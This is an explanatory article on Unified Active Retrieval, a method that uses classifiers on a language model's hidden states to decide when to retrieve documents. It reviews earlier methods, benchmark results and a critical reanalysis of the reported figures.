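# Unified Active Retrieval: Qinyuan Cheng's method for deciding when a language model should look things up

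## Why a model should not always retrieve, and how Cheng measured what a model knows

Unified Active Retrieval (UAR) is a method for deciding, for each request, whether a language model should look up documents before it answers. Qinyuan Cheng, Xiaonan Li and colleagues at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed it in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). Four small classifiers make this decision using the model's internal state. One predicts whether the model can already answer the question. Its training labels are made with a method from an earlier experiment, in which Cheng trained a model to say "I don't know".

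A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its knowledge of facts is stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training. When it lacks a fact, it often produces a fluent but invented answer, which researchers call a hallucination. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection such as Wikipedia or the open web and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The simplest systems search for every request. Active retrieval, which many papers call adaptive retrieval, means deciding for each request whether to search.

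Whether a model should retrieve depends partly on its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer reliably from memory and those it cannot. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to distinguish between the two, and a model can have it without expressing it in words. As a model reads a question, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A classifier can learn to estimate from these numbers whether the model is likely to answer correctly, and UAR uses this kind of classifier.

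### What retrieval costs

Retrieval does help on average. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, had the model Falcon3-10B answer 3,600 questions from each of three datasets, with and without Wikipedia passages. They defined the gain on a question as the logarithm of the ratio between the quality of the two answers:

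gain = log [(quality with retrieval + ε) / (quality without retrieval + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average gain was positive on every dataset. On HotpotQA, however, whose questions require combining several facts, more than 30% of questions had a negative gain. Many of those losses may be slight, since the gains cluster around zero and the quality scores measure closeness of meaning on a continuous scale.

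Retrieval can also cause a model to make errors. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, correctly answered that German Shepherds often serve as seeing-eye dogs. When the researchers added retrieved passages on the topic, it got the question wrong.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how badly a useless passage can mislead a model. They instructed a model to answer from the passage alone and to output a fixed "no response" if the answer was not there. They defined the passage's distracting effect as 1 minus the probability of that output. When they gave seven models the passage containing the right answer together with a strong distractor, one scoring above 0.8, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the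 model. For example, the small model Falcon-3-3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose* and the distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to call the connection a misconception.

Better search does not solve this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking distract the model more than those lower down, and that adding a second ranking step made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. Passages that the search system mistakes for relevant ones tend to mislead the model too. The effect varies with the kind of irrelevant passage. *MUDDLE* (2026), a study of how models cope with distracting documents, cites earlier evidence that some off-topic documents even help.

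Searching also takes time. The system has to convert the query into numbers, search a database, wait for the network and sometimes re-rank the results. *L-RAG* (2026) describes these steps as often the largest part of the delay in working systems. The delay depends heavily on hardware. In *TeleRAG* (2025), which measured six RAG pipelines, retrieval took 10.5% of the response time for single requests and 28.3% for batches of four when the search index was on a graphics processor. With the search on an ordinary processor, the whole response took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. Deciding whether to search adds its own delay. The check in *L-RAG* takes about 50 milliseconds, and at one setting it saves time only if a search takes longer than 192 milliseconds.

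Retrieval has little to offer for requests that need no outside facts. In the UAR paper, Cheng and colleagues ran Llama2-7B-chat, a chat model Meta released in 2023, with retrieval always off and then always on. Retrieval lowered accuracy from 26.91% to 23.65% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.67% to 49.57% on DROP, where the prompt already contains the passage needed for each question. It also lowered accuracy on WebQuestions, which does ask for facts, from 59.79% to 53.99%. But it raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 62.15% to 68.73%, so neither setting was best for all four datasets.

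### Three earlier ways of deciding

Cheng and colleagues compare UAR with three methods from 2023. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, decides whether to search as the model writes. The model drafts the next sentence without documents and keeps it if every token has a probability above a set threshold. If any token falls below, the system searches with a query based on the draft, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. The system never searches at a threshold of 0 and searches at every sentence at a threshold of 1. Because a wrong draft makes a bad query, FLARE can first mask the low-probability words or turn them into a question. For example, if the draft wrongly states that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the query can ask which university he attended. FLARE assumes that low probability indicates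 missing knowledge, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that this holds poorly for the Llama 2 chat models.

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead trained the model itself to call for a search. They asked GPT-4 whether documents from the web would help produce a better response to sample instructions. A smaller model learned to imitate GPT-4's judgements and was used to label a large training corpus. The final model, trained on that corpus, emits a special marker whenever it calls for retrieval. But GPT-4's judgements depend on the task, not on what the model being trained has memorised, so an easy factual question and an obscure one can get the same label.

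SKR, a method from Wang and colleagues, does account for what the particular model can do. They had the model answer each training question with and without retrieved passages. They dropped questions where both answers were wrong, and labeled the rest known if the unaided answer was at least as good and unknown if retrieval improved it. They then tried four ways of predicting the label for a new question. One trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, as a classifier. Another used the labels of the most similar training questions and did slightly better, averaging 68.15 across five datasets with InstructGPT, compared with 66.80 for BERT.

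Cheng and colleagues compared UAR with the BERT variant of SKR, which is not SKR's strongest version. SKR's original questions yielded only 15 unknown and 143 known examples for Llama2-7B-chat, too few to train on, so they trained it on their own labels, the same ones they used for UAR's knowledge classifier. BERT takes the wording of the question as input, while UAR's classifier takes the hidden state of the model that will answer it.

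Each of the three methods relies on a single criterion, and it is easy to find requests where that criterion fails. A rap about staying positive may contain many improbable words, which would trigger an unnecessary search in FLARE. Self-RAG's criterion favours a search for the capital of the United States, which any recent model can supply. And a model may be sure who runs Google but be out of date. UAR combines four criteria: whether the user asked for a search, whether the task needs facts, whether the answer changes over time, and whether the model knows it. The last is the hardest to label, and UAR draws on Cheng's earlier work to do it.

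### The refusal experiment

Cheng did doctoral work at Fudan under Xipeng Qiu. Much of it was on making language models truthful, including honesty training data for MOSS, a chat model Qiu's group released in 2023. Cheng shares first authorship of the UAR paper equally with Xiaonan Li.

Earlier in 2024, Cheng, Sun and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to decline the questions it would get wrong. Their paper, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its results are dated because they come from Llama-2-7b-chat, which later models far outperform, but its labelling method has lasted.

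The researchers used TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with reference answers. For each question they sampled ten answers from the model, with enough randomness that the answers could differ. They graded an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word, a test that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on this dataset. They used the share of correct answers as a measure of the model's confidence and set a threshold for counting a question as known. In the main experiments the threshold was 1.0, so a question counted as known only if all ten answers were correct, and as unknown otherwise.

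Cheng's team calls the result an Idk ("I don't know") dataset. The training target is one of the model's own correct answers if the question is known, and a fixed refusal if it is unknown. The refusal begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge" and then says that the model is unsure of the answer. Of the 11,313 test questions, 45.05% were known to Llama-2-7b-chat and the rest were unknown.

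Cheng and colleagues sorted the model's behaviour on the test questions into four "knowledge quadrants":

- Known knowns: the model answers, and the answer is correct.
- Known unknowns: the model declines a question labelled unknown.
- Unknown knowns: the model declines a question labelled known.
- Unknown unknowns: the model answers, and the answer is wrong.

The truthful rate is the share of all questions in the first two quadrants. The researchers compared several ways of raising it. Prompting instructs the model to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the targets in the Idk dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to train the model to prefer a correct answer to a refusal on known questions, and a refusal to a wrong answer on unknown ones. In best-of-ten sampling, the fine-tuned model writes ten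 responses, and a separate scoring model trained on similar pairs picks one.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% |

After fine-tuning, the model answered 28.57% of all questions correctly, down from 37.36% with prompting, because it refused too often. It refused more than four in ten of the questions labelled known, which amounts to 19.24% of all questions. When it did answer, it was right about 83% of the time. DPO and best-of-ten recovered the lost correct answers, plausibly because their training pairs directly penalise needless refusals.

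The researchers also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on Idk datasets built from two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. Correct answers dropped to 18.35% with Mistral's labels and 8.85% with Baichuan's, and the truthful rate also fell. They argue that labels have to match something inside the model being trained. If Llama can answer a question that Baichuan cannot, Baichuan's label trains Llama to refuse something it knows, so Llama can learn only what unknown questions tend to look like. But the borrowed datasets also contained more unknown questions, which alone pushes a model towards refusing, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor et al., 2024) gives some evidence against the researchers' explanation. It reports that many models can estimate the uncertainty of other models as well as their own, so the questions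 that different models can answer may overlap a good deal without being the same.

### What the strict threshold does to the labels

Suppose the model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten. Its score of 0.9 is below 1.0, so the question counts as unknown and the training target becomes a refusal, even though a user who asked once would probably have got the right answer.

Chance also affects the labels. If the model has a 90% probability of being right on each independent attempt, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). At 95%, the figure is about 60%. Two questions that the model handles equally well can easily get opposite labels. A correct answer in unexpected wording also fails the word-for-word test, and one such failure is enough to change a question's label.

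In the UAR paper, Llama2-7B-chat correctly answered 62.15% of the TriviaQA validation questions in a single attempt without retrieval. The refusal test came from the same set. The threshold labelled only 45.05% of the questions as known, so at least 17 in every hundred were labelled unknown even though the model answered them correctly.

The threshold also inflates the truthful rate. If the model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, it gets credit for either a correct answer or a refusal. A model that refused every question would score 54.95% on the TriviaQA test, which makes the 66.93% for prompting less impressive. The researchers used Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, to see whether the training carried over. There, 75.35% of questions were unknown, so refusing every question would have scored higher than the best trained model, which reached 72.30%. Cheng and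 colleagues observed that the truthful rate rises with the threshold and concluded that a strict threshold helps the model tell known from unknown. But some of that rise must come from the increase in questions on which a refusal counts as correct.

A follow-up by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, traced the excess refusals to the labels. Questions with nearly identical hidden states often had opposite labels. For example, the model correctly answered which city Chicago O'Hare airport is in, but got the same question about Chicago Rockford airport wrong. Labels also become outdated, because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. In a trial on another model and dataset, a light round of training improved the model's results on 69% of the questions it had mostly got wrong, but those questions would still have been labelled for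 refusal. The conflicting labels for similar hidden states matter particularly for UAR, because its classifier uses only hidden states.

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or look it up. The refusal paper trained models to say so. UAR labels questions in the same way, counting a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are correct, but it uses the labels to train a classifier that triggers a search and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The strict threshold is easier to defend for searching than for refusing. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, refusing deprives the user of an answer that was probably right, whereas searching adds some delay and a risk of distraction but still gives the user an answer. However, the search then has to improve on a model that was already right 90% of the time, and UAR's labels don't indicate whether it will.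 SKR's labels did, because Wang and colleagues ran the search before assigning them.

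## The four classifiers and their accuracy on labelled questions

Cheng and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained a separate classifier for each of UAR's four criteria: intent, facts, time and self-knowledge. The intent classifier detects requests for a search.

### One reading of the request

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. UAR uses the last layer's hidden state for the final token of the request. This hidden state carries information about the whole request because each token's hidden state draws on all the tokens before it. In Llama2-7B-chat, it has 4,096 entries.

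Each classifier is a single layer with two outputs. If h is the hidden state, the classifier computes

z = Wh + b

where W is a grid of weights with two rows and b is a pair of constants. The larger of the two numbers in z settles the prediction. Geometrically, this places one flat boundary in the space of hidden states, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. A classifier for the 7B model has only 8,194 parameters, compared with about seven billion in the model.

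The classifiers add almost no computation because the model has to process the request anyway to answer it. If they indicate that a search is needed, UAR puts the retrieved passages after the request, so the model can reuse the hidden states it has already computed and process only the new text.

### Where the training examples came from

Cheng and colleagues lacked examples of users asking for a search for the intent classifier, so they wrote ten by hand, such as an instruction to retrieve information before answering, and used a language model to generate 3,000 more. They kept 2,000 of these for training and split the rest between validation and testing. They then took 52,949 ordinary instructions and factual questions and attached a search request to half of them, either before or after the user's text.

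Cheng and colleagues trained the time classifier on time-sensitive questions from TAQA and an equal number of questions with stable answers, sampled from TriviaQA. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built TAQA for *Set the Clock*, a study of which year's facts a model gives in its answers. They had GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia tables that contain dates, and kept those with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, such as "Who is the current captain of Leicester City F.C.?"

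The facts classifier also used all of these TAQA and TriviaQA questions as examples of requests that need facts. Its negative examples were 22,801 instructions from Self-RAG's training data that GPT-4 had labelled as not needing retrieval. The self-knowledge classifier used TriviaQA alone, with the same strict labels as the refusal experiment.

### The order of the decisions

UAR applies the four predictions in a fixed order:

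1. If the user asked for a search, retrieve.
2. Otherwise, if the task needs no facts, do not retrieve.
3. Otherwise, if the answer changes over time, retrieve.
4. Otherwise, retrieve only if the model does not know the answer.

UAR retrieves if the user asked for a search, or if the task needs facts and either the answer changes over time or the model doesn't know it.

Cheng and colleagues give example requests for each route. "Could you help me research this question?" leads to a search at step 1, whatever the question is. A request for a rap about staying positive stops at step 2 without a search. A question about who runs Google reaches step 3 and triggers a search. The remaining examples reach step 4. The model can name the author of *Harry Potter*, so it answers directly. It cannot name the country where Michael J. Fox was born, so UAR searches.

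Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, describe step 2 differently from the UAR paper, which gives the order listed above. They write that UAR retrieves whenever a request needs facts and moves on to the time and self-knowledge checks only for requests that don't. The *Harry Potter* question would then always trigger a search, and the self-knowledge classifier would never judge a factual question.

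The order of the classifiers also affects how much an error matters. If the facts classifier wrongly labels a request as needing no facts, no later step can trigger a search. If the time classifier fails to detect that an answer changes over time, the self-knowledge classifier may still trigger a search.

### Results on AR-Bench

To measure these decisions, Cheng and colleagues built AR-Bench, a benchmark of four tasks with 8,000 requests each. Half the requests in each task are labelled "retrieve", so random guessing scores about 50%.

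| Task | Labelled "retrieve" | Labelled "do not retrieve" |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4,000 requests with a search request attached | 4,000 requests without one |
| Facts | 2,000 TAQA questions and 2,000 unknown TriviaQA questions | 4,000 Self-RAG instructions |
| Time | 4,000 TAQA questions | 4,000 known TriviaQA questions |
| Self-knowledge | 4,000 unknown TriviaQA questions | 4,000 known TriviaQA questions |

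The intent task uses equal numbers of known TriviaQA questions and Self-RAG instructions. The next table shows the accuracy of each method with 7B models. The last column shows the accuracy of each UAR classifier when used alone on its own task.

| Task | FLARE | Self-RAG | SKR | UAR | UAR's classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 61.95% | 64.26% | 58.73% | 91.88% | 98.29% |
| Facts | 56.76% | 72.82% | 42.94% | 90.38% | 99.66% |
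| Time | 53.69% | 47.45% | 76.61% | 86.69% | 99.41% |
| Self-knowledge | 53.59% | 55.95% | 70.28% | 72.32% | 72.56% |
| Overall | 56.50% | 60.12% | 62.14% | 85.32% | |

With 13B models the overall scores are similar: 86.33% for UAR and 62.70% for SKR, the best of the others.

Much of UAR's overall lead comes from the benchmark's design, which averages over four criteria when each earlier method uses only one. Every question in the time task needs facts, for example, so Self-RAG has no basis for separating the two halves and scores close to chance. SKR does worse than chance on the facts task, presumably because its classifier was trained only on trivia questions and has no sound way to classify a request for a poem. These results support the claim that a single criterion isn't enough for mixed requests, but they don't show that UAR applies any one criterion much better than a method designed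 for it.

On the self-knowledge task, where SKR and UAR use the same criterion and training labels, UAR leads by only 2 points at 7B and 5 points at 13B. FLARE does poorly there even though Cheng and colleagues tuned its probability threshold on AR-Bench itself.

The benchmark also doesn't separate the criteria as cleanly as intended. SKR doesn't check whether a question is time-sensitive, yet it scores 76.61% on the time task. Without retrieval, Llama2-7B-chat answers only 16.43% of TAQA questions correctly, but it can answer every TriviaQA question in the task. A classifier that predicts only whether the model can answer a question can therefore get most of the time task right.

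### The self-knowledge bottleneck

Three of UAR's classifiers are nearly perfect when tested alone, but UAR as a whole scores 86.69% on the time task. The gap comes from the TriviaQA questions labelled as known. UAR skips the search for one of these only if the time classifier labels it stable and the self-knowledge classifier then labels it known.

The reported scores allow a reconstruction of how often this happens. Suppose UAR retrieves for 99.4% of the TAQA questions, in line with the time classifier's accuracy alone, and let p be the share of known TriviaQA questions that it correctly leaves without a search. The two halves of the task are equal in size, so

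86.69% = ½ × 99.4% + ½ × p

which gives p ≈ 74%. About one known question in four triggers an unnecessary search.

Cheng and colleagues do not report this figure. The calculation assumes that the time classifier is equally accurate on both halves and that the other classifiers rarely change the outcome for TAQA questions. Neither assumption affects the result much. If all the time classifier's errors fell on TAQA questions, UAR would retrieve for 98.8% of those questions and p would be 74.6%. If it retrieved for all of them, p would be 73.4%.

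The reported accuracy on the intent task, 91.88%, is consistent with known questions wrongly triggering a search 26% of the time. About 2,000 of the task's items are known TriviaQA questions with no search request attached. A 26% error rate on these would produce 520 errors, or 6.5% of the task. Adding the intent classifier's own error rate of 1.71% gives a predicted accuracy of 91.8%.

The facts task fits less well. If UAR handles 74% of known questions correctly, its score of 72.32% on the self-knowledge task implies that it identifies about 71% of unknown ones. The facts task contains 2,000 unknown questions, and missing 29% of them would lower accuracy to about 92%, but the reported figure is 90.38%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the intent classifier mistaking ordinary instructions for search requests.

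On these estimates, the self-knowledge classifier causes roughly nine in ten of UAR's errors on AR-Bench. The benchmark counts some of the classifier's mistakes more than once because it reuses questions across tasks. If the model knows the answers to about 45% of the 11,313 TriviaQA validation questions, as in the refusal experiment, only about 5,100 known questions are available for three tasks that each use 4,000, so any two of those tasks must share at least 2,900.

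A larger classifier helps only a little. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the entire 7B model to classify questions as known or unknown, accuracy rose from 72.56% to 75.65%. With the 13B model, it rose from 73.48% to 76.28%. Such a classifier would also require running a second large model for each request. Chance in the strict labels may also limit how accurate any classifier can be.

More training data would probably not help much either. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a similar linear classifier on the hidden states of six newer models to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly. The classifier did as well with 2,560 TriviaQA questions as with 48,540. The choice of layer might matter more. UAR uses only the last layer, but in their tests accuracy levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer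 usually lay between the midpoint and the end.

### Self-knowledge or the wording of the question

SKR's classifier, which sees only the text of the question, is nearly as accurate as UAR's at 7B. UAR's classifier may therefore also rely largely on the question's topic and wording. If a model is good at geography and poor at sport, for example, a classifier can do fairly well by recognising the topic, without information about the particular fact.

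Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, estimated how much such cues contribute. They trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly, using only the question's representation in a text model with 22.7 million parameters, too few to store much knowledge. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question Llama answers correctly receives a higher score than one it answers incorrectly, where chance is 50%. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the text-only classifier reached 82.6% and a classifier using Llama's own hidden states reached 88.8%, so most of the apparent self-knowledge was available from the question alone.

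When Seo and colleagues split ParaRel so that the test questions covered different subjects from the training questions, both scores fell sharply, to 57.6% for the text-only classifier and 70.3% for the one using hidden states. The hidden-state classifier still scored almost 13 points higher, so hidden states do contain information about what the model knows. That information is hard to distinguish from topic cues when the training and test questions cover the same subjects.

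Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA, so their results are more relevant to UAR. On held-out TriviaQA questions, a classifier using only the text of the question beat one using hidden states for five of the six models. On questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, which neither classifier had trained on, the hidden-state classifier did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. AR-Bench tests self-knowledge only on TriviaQA, where text cues are most useful, so it may understate the advantage of hidden states on other factual questions.

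That advantage did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K's school problems, the hidden-state classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. UAR's decision order offers some protection against these errors, because the facts classifier should filter out a mathematics problem before the self-knowledge classifier has any effect.

### Time-sensitivity or the style of a dataset

AR-Bench items come from the same datasets as UAR's training data, though none appear in it. This overlap matters most for the classifiers that score above 99%. In the facts task, half the items are short questions and half are instructions that GPT-4 judged not to need retrieval, so a classifier could separate many of them by format. The task has no long instructions that need facts, such as a request for a biography, and no reading questions that come with the relevant passage. DROP consists of such reading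 questions, and the 7B version of UAR searched for about half of them.

In the time task, every TAQA question is labelled "retrieve" and every TriviaQA question is labelled "do not retrieve". TAQA questions also have a recognisable style. Many contain words such as "current", "latest" or "most recent", and GPT-4 wrote them all under instructions to use full names and avoid pronouns, whereas TriviaQA questions come from quizzes.

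The labels are also wrong for some questions. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, estimate that about 6% of TriviaQA questions have answers that change, including who is fifth in line to the British throne. At that rate, AR-Bench would label about 240 changing questions as stable. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 TAQA questions by hand and found five that were no longer time-sensitive because GPT-4 had added a condition, which suggests about 100 more wrong labels. A perfect judge of time-sensitivity would then disagree with about 340 of the 8,000 labels and score about 96%. UAR's time classifier scored 99.41%, so it probably learned to tell the datasets apart to some extent. But the 6% may be too high, because it comes from an automatic classifier that mistakes stable questions for changing ones more often than the reverse, and because questions the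 model knows may include fewer changing ones.

Pletenev and colleagues also tested UAR's time judgement on new questions, most of them from users of an AI chat assistant. They measured weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. On the English version, UAR scored 0.50, below the 0.637 they report for random guessing. Their own classifier scored 0.913, but they had trained it on questions from the same collection, an advantage UAR also has on AR-Bench. General-purpose models given ten examples in the prompt are a fairer comparison. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.879 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.794.

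UAR's score may be unreliable. Pletenev and colleagues describe UAR as a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model rather than a small classifier on a frozen one, and the average they list for it across seven languages is lower than each of the seven scores. Still, the score is far enough below 99% to suggest that the time classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the datasets it was built from.

A yes-or-no label is also a coarse measure of time-sensitivity. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from within an hour to never. For 1,121 of their 4,031 questions, the class depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, then stays the same until the next Games. UAR's rule is to search in both cases, and also when asked who holds an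 office that changes hands every few years, even if the model finished training last month.

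## Whether better retrieval decisions give better answers

Retrieval decisions matter only if they improve answers or save searches. Cheng and colleagues measured both on six datasets. Questions in DROP and GSM8K require no outside facts. Questions in TAQA and FreshQA are about things that change, so they all call for a search. Most questions in TriviaQA and WebQuestions are about stable facts, which the model may or may not know. They had trained UAR's classifiers on questions from TAQA and TriviaQA, but not on any from the other four datasets.

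The experiments used Google for the two time-sensitive datasets and a standard passage retriever for the rest. An answer to DROP, TriviaQA or WebQuestions counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. A GPT-3.5 model judged the answers to TAQA and FreshQA. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two Llama 2 chat models. The figures in brackets are the share of questions for which UAR searched.

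| Dataset | Never, 7B | Always, 7B | UAR, 7B | Never, 13B | Always, 13B | UAR, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 57.67 | 49.57 | 52.55 (49.7%) | 58.76 | 54.16 | 58.55 (3.7%) |
| GSM8K | 26.91 | 23.65 | 26.91 (0.1%) | 40.64 | 37.68 | 40.64 (0.0%) |
| TriviaQA | 62.15 | 68.73 | 69.02 (50.1%) | 63.18 | 71.02 | 71.71 (48.5%) |
| WebQuestions | 59.79 | 53.99 | 60.53 (25.0%) | 57.63 | 54.08 | 59.20 (31.2%) |
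| TAQA | 16.43 | 34.49 | 34.46 (99.7%) | 11.14 | 34.20 | 34.14 (99.6%) |
| FreshQA | 35.64 | 65.35 | 59.74 (78.5%) | 34.98 | 62.05 | 55.45 (73.3%) |
| Overall | 43.10 | 49.23 | 50.49 | 44.39 | 52.09 | 53.26 |

UAR had the best overall score at both model sizes and searched for only about half the questions, averaged over the six datasets. The earlier methods all did worse than searching every time. At 7B, FLARE scored 48.50, SKR 47.17 and Self-RAG 35.98. Self-RAG's score is weak evidence about its retrieval decisions, because Self-RAG starts from the Llama 2 base models and the other methods use the chat models. On GSM8K, it rightly searched for only 4.9% of the problems but still solved only 16.07% of the full set.

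### Where the gain comes from

Most of UAR's lead over constant retrieval comes from WebQuestions. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks to about 0.2 points for the 7B model and 0.3 for the 13B model.

On WebQuestions, the 7B model did worse with retrieval than without it, and UAR beat both settings by searching for a quarter of the questions. Assuming the model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, UAR's accuracy can differ from the "never" setting only on the quarter it searched. Its overall lead of 0.74 points therefore means that searching raised accuracy on those questions by an estimated 0.74 / 0.25, or about 3 points. UAR can differ from the "always" setting only on the other three quarters, so its 6.54-point lead means that searching would have lowered accuracy there by an estimated 6.54 / 0.75, or almost 9 points.

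Cheng and colleagues suggest that some retrieved documents disrupt correct knowledge in the model. The prompts may also contribute. The model received only the question when it answered without retrieval, but the prompt with retrieval ended with an instruction to give the answer now. That instruction could produce shorter replies, which are less likely to contain the reference answer.

On TriviaQA, the benefit was fewer searches, as UAR matched constant retrieval with half as many. The same calculation gives a rise of almost 14 points from searching the half that UAR chose and practically no change from searching the other half. SKR searched for nearly as many questions, 48.9%, but scored only 65.39%, about what would be expected from picking the same number of questions at random. This is hard to reconcile with SKR's results on AR-Bench, where it was only 2 points less accurate than UAR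 at telling known from unknown questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to SKR's use of a separate model, but that doesn't explain why its choices would be no better than random.

When Cheng and colleagues varied the number of retrieved documents from one to ten, UAR's advantage on TriviaQA was largest with few documents. With more, retrieving for every question worked about as well, perhaps because useful passages were further down the ranking.

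### The failures on DROP and FreshQA

The 7B version of UAR searched for half of the DROP questions, and accuracy on those questions fell by roughly 10 points. FLARE searched for 9.6% of the questions and scored 56.98%, more than 4 points above UAR. SKR searched more often than UAR but still scored slightly higher, at 53.00%.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the 7B model's hidden states carry too little information, since the 13B version searched for only 3.7% of DROP items. Alternatively, the facts classifier's training examples may have included no reading passages like DROP's. DROP items would then resemble neither class, and how the classifier labels them may be partly chance. Nobody has tested either explanation.

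On FreshQA, by contrast, UAR searched too little. It should have searched every time, but it skipped 21.5% of questions at 7B and 26.7% at 13B. The reported percentages all fit a test set of 303 questions, which would mean 65 skipped questions for the smaller model and 81 for the larger one. Constant retrieval answered 17 more questions correctly than UAR at 7B and 20 more at 13B. At 7B, searching would have raised accuracy on the skipped questions by about 26 points, nearly as much as the 30-point gain across the whole dataset.

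Picking the better of always retrieving and never retrieving for each whole dataset would give an average of about 52.2 at 7B and 54.1 at 13B, above UAR's 50.5 and 53.3. No real system could follow this rule, because it requires knowing which dataset a request came from and having already graded both settings on that dataset. At 7B, UAR's shortfall comes almost entirely from DROP and FreshQA, where it is more than 5 points behind on each. At 13B, nearly all of the shortfall comes from FreshQA.

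Choosing question by question helped UAR beat the rule only on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. In this test, accuracy depended far more on recognising the kind of request than on judging whether the model knew a particular fact.

### Recognising answers that change

UAR searched for 99.7% of TAQA questions but only 78.5% of FreshQA questions, although both sets are time-sensitive. Its time classifier may have partly learned TAQA's style, which would explain the gap.

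A separate test for time does seem necessary. Pletenev and colleagues measured how uncertain eleven models were on 400 questions, half with stable answers and half with answers that change over time. Uncertainty correlated with changeability at only 0.17 to 0.35, so a model can be sure of an answer that is out of date. They also put the questions to GPT-4o through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its searches correlated at 0.66 and 0.77 with two measures of changeability, the human labels and their own classifier's predictions, but at no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's criteria for searching, but in this sample changeability predicted its searches much better than uncertainty did.

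RecencyQA shows how hard finer judgements are. In this dataset, Piryani and colleagues sort questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change. They took questions from three existing datasets, including FreshQA, and had Llama 3.3 70B write more. The same model then labelled each question 13 times, and the class it chose most often became the main label. When people checked 240 questions, they agreed with the label 76% of the time.

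Six open models predicted the class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best, with 52% correct when given a few examples in the prompt, or 79% if a neighbouring class also counts. Piryani and colleagues then gave Gemma the same question in two contexts where the correct class differs, such as during and between Olympic Games. It was right in 47% of the first contexts and 45% of the second, but in both for only 15% of questions. Independent guesses with those success rates would both be right 21% of the time, so Gemma apparently tended to keep its prediction when the context changed. UAR's time classifier doesn't use the date unless the user mentions it.

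In *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026) built a system with a router that predicts whether a question needs a search and whether it concerns the present, a specific time in the past or no particular time. The system then favours passages from a suitable range of years. This handles cases that UAR's yes-or-no label misses, such as a question about who held an office in 2016. The answer will not change, but a search can easily return a passage about the current holder.

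They compared the system with a fixed filter that keeps passages dated within two years of the year in the question. On 193 questions about six selected subjects, such as the chief executive of Apple, exact matches rose from 68.4% to 76.2%. On 77 questions generated from templates, the two scored almost the same, and on 500 questions from the TimeQA dataset, the difference was not statistically significant.

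When Agarwal and colleagues turned off the decision to search and always retrieved, every answer score stayed the same on all three test sets. The router had skipped retrieval for only ten questions, all simple items such as arithmetic. Restricting passages to the right subject and picking the right sentence from them did help. Skipping retrieval could hardly have raised scores in this test, though, because the system copies answers out of passages and has no language model whose memory it could use instead.

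Their first learned router is more directly relevant to UAR. They trained it on about 80,000 questions labelled by simple text rules, and it scored 0.997 on test questions labelled by the same rules. On 36 hand-written questions designed to break those rules, such as timeless questions that mention a year, it got only 12 right. In the full system it wrongly skipped searches, and exact matches on the template questions fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. With pairs of questions that differed in a single time cue and better labels, it got 29 of the 36 hand-written questions right. Across the full set of 770 test questions, the improved router only matched the hand-written rules.

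### Simpler ways to decide

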